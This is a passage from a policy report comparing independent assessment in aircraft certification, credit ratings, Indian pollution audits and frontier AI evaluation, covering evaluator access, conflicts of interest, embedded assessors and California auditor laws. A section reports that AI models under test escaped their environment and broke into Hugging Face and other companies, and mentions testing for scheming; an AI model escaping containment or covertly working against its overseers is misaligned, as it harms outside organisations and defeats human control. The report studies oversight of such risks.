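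China's rule was the better one on the evidence available at the time. A needless grounding of a few weeks is expensive, but a third crash would have been far worse. A single worldwide regulator with the FAA's standard of proof would have let the aircraft fly for longer, which is a reason to have several regulators even if they all read the same documents.

### Europe's second look

EASA did much more of its own work before it let the MAX return. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegation, and would carry out a wider review of the flight controls. It also wanted a full understanding of both accidents and proof that crews had adequate training. Its pilots flew their own tests from Vancouver in September 2020. Canada also did an independent review.

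The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020, and Canada and EASA lifted theirs in January 2021. China's regulator cleared the modified design in December 2021. EASA and Canada allowed pilots to cut the power to a false stall warning, which loudly shakes the control column and had distracted the crews in both accidents. The FAA's procedures did not include this step. EASA also temporarily banned autopilot use for certain precise landing approaches and persuaded Boeing to develop an additional source of angle-of-attack data, first for the 737-10 and then for the rest of the fleet.

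EASA has since said that it will examine more of the critical systems on American aircraft itself. It still relies on the FAA for the rest, and could hardly stop without hiring a second set of specialists for every part of an airliner.

### What a second review is worth

Duplicate review costs money and delays deliveries. It takes specialists away from other work, and smaller regulators have few to spare. Two authorities may ask for different changes to the same aircraft, which makes it harder for pilots to move between airlines. A government could also use validation to delay a foreign manufacturer and give its own manufacturer time to catch up.

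A foreign regulator's review is more likely to be worthwhile if the regulator chooses well which areas to examine, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose the FAA misses a disastrous flaw in one of every 20 new designs, and a foreign regulator would catch half of the missed flaws in the areas it examines. If it chooses those areas mainly from the manufacturer's description, they might contain only a fifth of the missed flaws, and its review would reduce the chance that a design is approved with such a flaw from 5% to 4.5%. If it chooses better and the areas contain four-fifths of the missed flaws, the chance would fall to 3%.

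If each such flaw eventually costs $20 billion, the first kind of review is worth $100 million per design and the second $400 million, not counting lives saved. These inputs are guesses, but both reviews could duplicate the same amount of work, and most of the difference in value comes from what the second regulator examines.

A good way for a foreign regulator to choose which systems to review is to ask what each could do to the aircraft if it went wrong, and to ignore at first whether the manufacturer calls it new. A regulator using this test in 2016 would have selected any software that could move the stabilizer repeatedly without a pilot's command. But selecting it would not have been enough if the regulator had also accepted the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

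The two improvements that Congress has now required are the best evidence that review by a second regulator can add something. Canadian and European regulators had pressed for pilots to be able to silence a false stall warning, and EASA had asked for the extra angle-of-attack check. The FAA, after its own review, had been willing to return the MAX to service without either. Nobody can say whether these changes will prevent an accident.

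## Does it matter who pays and who chooses the assessor?

Issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and Boeing pays the engineers who act for the FAA. Critics partly blame these arrangements for the failures in credit rating and aircraft certification, but neither case shows what would have happened if somebody else had chosen and paid the assessors. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in India.

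### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. To limit the conflict of interest, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required each audit team to get a new certificate every two years, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

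These safeguards did not produce reliable audits. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but proper sampling and lab work at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this kind of auditor. They left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly selected the other 233 for a reformed one, which worked as follows:

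- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

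Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the usual system, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. The regression results imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | According to back-checks | According to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the back-checks found. They also reported particulates (soot and dust) at 75% to 100% of the permitted level for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found levels in that range at only 19%.

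Some of the gap under the usual system may not have been the auditors' fault, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. But advance notice would not make so many readings cluster just below the limit, and plants under the reformed system had the same notice. The researchers also chose many of the control plants for back-checks because their auditors worked under both systems, so the 28.8 points may not be typical of every auditor.

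About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the reformed system. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The average depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They put the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive.

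### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central fee and the back-checks together because they had too few plants to test each separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each contributed.

The reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the reformed system.

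Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the reformed system, relative to the others. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and they had used the auditors' first-year readings to show them how the accuracy score worked, so some auditors may have improved because they learned that their errors were visible. The reform had also raised reported pollution in the first year, before the bonus began.

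The evidence on back-checks alone is more tentative. Under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

The inequality used earlier for rating agencies, *g* > *p* × *L*, helps explain why the parts of the reform depended on each other. Random assignment lowers *g*, the gain from a false report, because a plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But a proper audit cost about $520 more than the usual practice, so an assigned auditor could still profit by inventing the readings. The highest fee was only $350 above the lowest, which would not have covered that extra cost. Auditors must also have cared about something else, such as losing their place in a well-paid scheme (part of *L*, the loss if caught).

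Back-checks raise *p*, the chance of discovery. Suppose an auditor files false reports on 15 plants, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check. The chance that at least one false report comes to light is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

In Gujarat, the colleges re-measured only a fifth of the readings, but false reports of compliance fell by four-fifths, so most of the improvement must have come from auditors changing their behaviour.

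Some evidence from financial accounting suggests that inspecting assessors' work can help even when the assessed party pays. Companies still hire their own auditors, but since 2002 a US oversight board has inspected those auditors' work. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors subject to these inspections did better work than auditors the board was not allowed to inspect. The uninspected auditors mostly audited foreign companies, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

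### When S&P began charging issuers

The history of credit ratings allows a test of the effect of who pays, separate from the effect of who chooses the assessor. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

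While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances would not explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well. The SEC created NRSRO status during this period, in 1975, but gave it to both agencies.

Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. This lowered the average issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974.

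This bias is small compared with what happened to mortgage securities, and it is compatible with White's view that concern for reputation kept agencies largely honest about corporate bonds in the decades after issuers began paying. S&P may also have been too strict when investors paid, so the comparison does not establish that its ratings became less accurate. But its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. A simple correction of earlier strictness should have raised ratings more widely.

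Charging investors for ratings can also create a conflict of interest. Coffee points out that some investors want generous ratings, because a high grade lets them hold a risky, high-yielding bond without appearing imprudent. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. This fits Partnoy's licence theory, since a rule that rewards high grades gives both issuers and buyers a reason to want them.

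The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers for ratings produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. As evidence, it notes that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. But an agency that rated every security three notches too high would also rank them correctly, and a bank or insurer that set its capital by those ratings would hold too little.

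### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other kinds of inspection mostly support the Gujarat result. In the research that Raji and colleagues review, car owners who could choose their inspectors picked lenient ones and were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more opportunity to sell other services also passed more cars that should have failed. However, a study of company takeovers found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent experts' reports.

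Familiarity can also make an assessor lenient. In nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, inspectors were easier on places they had inspected before. Studies of auditor rotation in accounting have mixed results, because a new auditor should be less lenient but needs time to learn what the previous one knew about the client.

Raji and colleagues also compared audit rules across industries. Every scheme in which the assessed party chose and paid a third-party auditor required some form of accreditation, and a minority of all the schemes required auditor rotation. Gujarat originally required accreditation and limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, yet its auditors routinely filed false reports. Accreditation shows that an auditor can measure pollution, but gives little assurance that the auditor did. The review recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose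 auditors, including those who examine AI systems, or that a central fund pay them.

### The Franken amendment

In 2010 Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed that a public board, overseen by the SEC, should choose the first agency to rate each mortgage security or other structured product. The Senate approved his amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill by a large majority. Issuers would still have paid for the rating, but the SEC would have capped the fee. Issuers could also have bought additional ratings or sold the product unrated.

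The main benefit of random assignment would have been to stop issuers from shopping for the first rating. In the earlier example with three honest agencies, it would cut the chance of an inflated rating from about 49% to 20%.

Coffee favours separating payment from choice, but sees several difficulties with the board. If it used a lottery or rotation, agencies would receive work whether or not their ratings were accurate, so they would have little reason to pay for research or check the loan data. If the board rewarded accuracy instead, it might need a decade or more of results to judge an agency, and would probably favour the three incumbents. Those incumbents might refuse to take part, leaving the board with little-known agencies whose ratings investors ignored. Politicians might also use the assignments as patronage.

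Coffee proposes that the board poll large investors and appoint the agency most of them prefer. Agencies would then compete for investors' approval rather than the issuer's. The proposal depends on most investors wanting accurate ratings, which he thinks is likely, although he accepts that some would prefer inflated ones.

A public board could also lead investors to think that the government endorsed the rating. They might then do less research of their own, even though the board had chosen the agency without examining the security. If the agency had no reason to examine the loans either, the board would have encouraged the reliance on ratings that Congress was trying to reduce elsewhere in the bill. A lottery should give investors less false assurance than a board that claims to select the best agency, as long as they know how the agency was chosen.

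Congress weakened the proposal in the final Act, telling the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff completed the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), but the commissioners expressed no view on its findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the study considered an assignment system, changes to an existing rule that gives rival agencies access to the hired agency's data, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable, which the SEC held in May 2013, but the SEC did not go on to create an assignment system.

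### Could the Gujarat reform work elsewhere?

The Gujarat reform depended on back-checkers being able to repeat the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. Nobody can check a bond rating this way, because it is a forecast that may take years to prove right or wrong. A second agency's opinion is a poor substitute if it rests on the same data, as happened with mortgage securities.

Regulators could still back-check the facts behind a rating. Clayton Holdings reviewed samples of mortgage files for the banks, and an examiner could do the same for a regulator. In aviation, the FAA could ask a different group of pilots to repeat a simulator test and compare their reaction times with those the manufacturer assumed. Either check could expose a false assumption before anyone relied on it, though it would not prove that the rating was right or the aircraft safe.

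Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it needed. But three agencies dominate credit ratings, and few engineers outside Boeing know its flight-control software well enough to assess it quickly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year where a client's business takes a long time to learn. That would preserve expertise, but it would also give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

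Finally, the regulator acted on the reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants at least once. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. This difference probably explains why the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution and the others did not. More honest reporting would have achieved much less in the dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cable, because the FAA's specialists had already reported the problem and their managers overruled them.

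## Who tests the most capable AI models, and on whose word

Gujarat's back-checkers could go to a factory and measure the same waste water again, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. The model runs on computers the developer controls. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore do most of the testing themselves. They publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, and invite outsiders to check some of the work.

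### The outside testers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. A few had early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence what these evaluators tested, when, and what they published. Several of the paper's 48 authors worked for evaluators, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

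METR, a non-profit, measures what advanced models can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. It accepts no payment for assessing risks, but AI companies give it free access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

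METR has also cautioned against reading too much into its work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, with no formal commitments about access. The post also quotes a warning from ARC, the organisation from which METR grew, that it would need to test the final version of GPT-4, and train it further itself, before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities.

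Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, OpenAI named Apollo, METR and the firm Pattern Labs among its outside testers. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what was relevant.

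Other testers are commercial contractors. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone who assesses a developer from the inside should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a weaker standard, that an evaluator should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets that standard, because it is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason not to upset a business partner.

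Two government bodies also test models before release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund them, so developers have no payments to withhold, but participation is voluntary and developers can stop supplying models. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes have had some of the deepest access, including to chains of thought and internal documents, but doubt that governments can hire enough specialists to do most of the auditing. METR is a partner of the UK institute and advises the European Union's AI Office, so a government's view of a model may not be fully independent of METR's.

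An outside tester's contribution depends on whether it runs its own tests or reviews the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, calls the second a confirmatory assessment. The assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions. This can expose bad reasoning, but an assessor who only reads the results cannot discover a dangerous behaviour that the developer's tests never provoked. In the opening example, the inspectors who read only their colleague's report had the same problem.

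### How much an audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system from the outside, with its safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Already done |
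| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and anything else that worries the auditor | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet |

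An AAL-1 auditor relies on the company's written statements about matters such as how it trained the model. Such an audit can catch honest mistakes but will probably miss deliberate deception. An AAL-2 auditor asks staff how they make decisions in practice and repeats a sample of the company's own tests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" because hardly any outside assessment had reached even that level by the end of 2025. Most assessments were brief and covered a model rather than the company behind it, and developers often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models is one of the few that the paper counts as AAL-1. According to METR, Anthropic had already published much of the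 evidence, which included its capability test results and observations of its models in use. METR had measured some of the same models earlier, but not for this review.

The 737 MAX case suggests how much an auditor's level of access can matter. An auditor working mainly from documents that Boeing selected would probably have missed the ten-second simulator test, while one who could read internal test records and question engineers would have had a fair chance of finding it.

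An audit can also be accurate about what it covers and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may have unreleased models with fewer restrictions than its public one, and an auditor who tests only the public model learns nothing about them. The developer may also relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit, so the results no longer describe the product people use.

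### The safety claims for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and some of the conclusions in its system card are much easier for outsiders to contradict than others.

Anthropic's claims about how Opus 5 handles harmful requests are the easiest to check. The company reported that the model gave harmless answers to a high share of single harmful requests and seldom refused innocent ones. In a new set of longer test conversations about elections, it gave fewer bad or borderline answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with an account can send the released model similar requests and publish the answers, so the company would take a risk by exaggerating. Outsiders have to test the model in more than one setting, because it handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds safety instructions, than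 when software developers used it without them.

Anthropic also said its tests showed that Opus 5 was generally better than Opus 4.8 at hacking and other cyber tasks. Outsiders can test this too, but to measure the model's full ability they need Anthropic to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests.

The hardest conclusion to check is about alignment, which is whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. That judgment depends partly on how Opus 5 behaves when Anthropic's staff use it and on whether they would notice if it misbehaved, neither of which people outside the company can observe.

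The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, disputes some of Anthropic's reasoning about the model's limits. Opus 5 had failed some experiments, and in one 24-hour study costing $10,000 it did nothing for eight hours. The blogger thinks a competent user would notice the problem, change the instructions and try again, so the failures are weak evidence of what such a user could get the model to do. The objection is reasonable, but thezvi had only what Anthropic had published to go on, and could not repeat the study to see whether better instructions would have helped.

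METR had more material when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic document, the Risk Report of February 2026. One section assessed the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the level of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence but did not find that the risk was high. This kind of public disagreement was missing from the mortgage securities market, where Clayton's reviewers reported only to the banks.

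### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give evaluators the access that employees have. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's principles for such work, including that the developer should have time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it.

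The companies were more cautious in private. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

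Trade secrets are a difficulty because the details of how a company trained a model may be both commercially valuable and the best evidence of whether the model is safe. The negotiators discussed having the companies' employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company is much less careful than another.

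Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

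Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so if it concludes that Anthropic is wrong, the public may find out only if Anthropic allows it. Anthropic says it keeps this control over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. It will consider allowing SecureBio more freedom after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable until then.

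On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms, many of which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces, are narrower:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run only |
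| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

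OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study. A rough calculation shows how much a narrow study could miss. If ten training runs were equally likely to contain a serious problem, and METR would find 80% of the problems in any run it examined, then examining one run would find 8% of all the problems. The largest run may well be the riskiest. If it contained half of the problems, METR would find 40% of the total by examining that run, and 50% if it missed nothing there.

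The rules on talking to staff may matter more. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about OpenAI is therefore unlikely to take it to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

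The agreement provides some protection against abuse. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to describe limits an essential part of the agreement. It at least lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. Buyers of rated securities had no comparable list of what the rating agencies had not checked.

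OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It plans a second, longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But the present terms don't give assessors the same level of access as employees. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

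METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks roughly like AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot examine the model's architecture and no one has publicly committed to continuing the arrangement for years. OpenAI's pilots give assessors some of the internal records expected at AAL-2, but for narrower questions.

### The pressure to keep access

METR's refusal of payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on AI companies for access. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so the companies will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing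 us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

Access therefore gives evaluators some of the same incentive to please the client that fees gave credit rating agencies. In the inequality *g* > *p* × *L*, *g* is the gain from pleasing the client. It can be large even for an unpaid evaluator, because an evaluator that loses access has little to study and may lose its staff to evaluators that still have access. The chance of discovery, *p*, is probably small when nobody else can see the same evidence.

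Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, explicitly compares AI evaluation with bond ratings. Evaluators are in a weaker position than the rating agencies were in one respect, because the September promises were voluntary and a developer that dislikes an evaluator may be able to manage without one. A bank that disliked one agency's grade usually still needed a grade from another to sell its bonds.

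There is little evidence so far that the pressure has changed what evaluators publish. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report and got much deeper access later that year. It also helped investigate OpenAI's security failure in July, and OpenAI still invited it back in November, although for a narrower study than METR wanted. Public criticism therefore does not automatically end a relationship. Outsiders cannot tell how often evaluators have softened a report or avoided a subject, because such decisions leave no public trace.

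Employees who talk to evaluators may face more risk than the evaluators do. By October OpenAI had dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the dismissals were justified, other staff have a reason to say less to the assessors OpenAI has since invited in.

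### When models under test broke into real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes both cases and mentions a later disclosure by Meta.

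These incidents are a good test of circular reliance because sealing off a dangerous test is a specific task that somebody has to do. In Anthropic's case, the contractor made the mistake, and Anthropic presumably believed that the environment was closed. The reliance was one-sided unless the contractor also expected Anthropic to notice any outside connection, and Freedman and Hadfield do not report what the contractor believed. Their account shows that the contractor made an error and that nobody at Anthropic noticed it for a long time, which is clearer evidence of weak monitoring than of circular reliance. They mention no contractor in OpenAI's case, where the models got past a barrier that OpenAI presumably thought was strong enough.

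They also do not name Anthropic's contractor, so their account does not show whether other developers used the same one. This matters for the risk to the whole industry. Suppose three developers each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has a 5% chance of making such a mistake in a year. The chance that at least one developer has an accident is about 14%, and the chance that all three do is about 0.01%. If they share one contractor, and it makes the same mistake for every client, both figures are 5%, so accidents would be rarer but each would affect all three companies.

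No outside evaluator found either fault. Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it noticed too. Anthropic found its own breaches only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. News of another company's failure led Anthropic to check more, which is the opposite of what happens in circular reliance.

The disclosures make concealment less likely to be the main explanation, but they do not rule it out, because a company that reports some incidents may not have reported them all. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

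Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That seems right for Anthropic's breaches, which went unnoticed for months, but less so for OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had seen signs of an intrusion. Freedman and Hadfield want governments to license independent verifiers, and Freedman runs an organisation that promotes the idea. They also say that Boeing would not be the only one to decide whether a faulty aircraft could fly. The MAX is an awkward precedent for their argument, because the FAA's key certification engineers did not know about the redesign of MCAS, even though the agency was there to review Boeing's work. An evaluator inside Anthropic might have found the breaches earlier, but only by examining the test records, which Anthropic's own staff could also have done.

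Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anyone who relies on the investigators' findings is therefore also relying on AI systems to have read the records correctly.

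## Laws and bills that would have governments rely on AI auditors

METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators work inside AI companies with the companies' permission. Several US states and some members of Congress want a firmer basis for outside audits. Some proposals would make audits compulsory, while others would keep them voluntary but give them some value in court. Giving audits that value raises Partnoy's question of whether an approval can be worth having even if it is inaccurate.

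### California's disclosure law

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The next year he signed a compromise, Senate Bill 53. Under it, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills dozens of people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if they don't comply.

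SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check these documents. An earlier version of the bill called for independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally, but the state's public records law does not cover reports of those assessments.

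*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies know the most about the technology, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far California has trusted companies more than it has verified what they say. CalMatters notes that companies must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so a break-in like those of 2026 might not qualify.

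New York and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### California licenses the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) covers audits that companies need to comply with California law. From January 2029, anyone who conducts one must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

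Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) creates a higher, optional status, independent verification organization (IVO), which the agency can give to an auditor with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency had until January 2028 to set the criteria, but California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom issued after the summer's break-ins, moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. The order also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the auditor registry.

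Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and a developer that does can choose and pay the auditor itself. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying only for a pass, but the company can still take next year's work to a more agreeable auditor. SB 813 also sets no limit on how many years an IVO can work for the same client.

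The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO that misrepresents its findings, has a serious conflict of interest or does poor work. But SB 813 does not require the agency to repeat any part of an audit, so the agency may learn about poor work only from a complaint or an accident. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance, but not on how many systems it approved or what happened to them later. Even the 2006 law on credit rating agencies, which barred the SEC from regulating their methods, required them to submit statistics on how their past ratings had performed.

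### Connecticut, Congress, the White House and Europe

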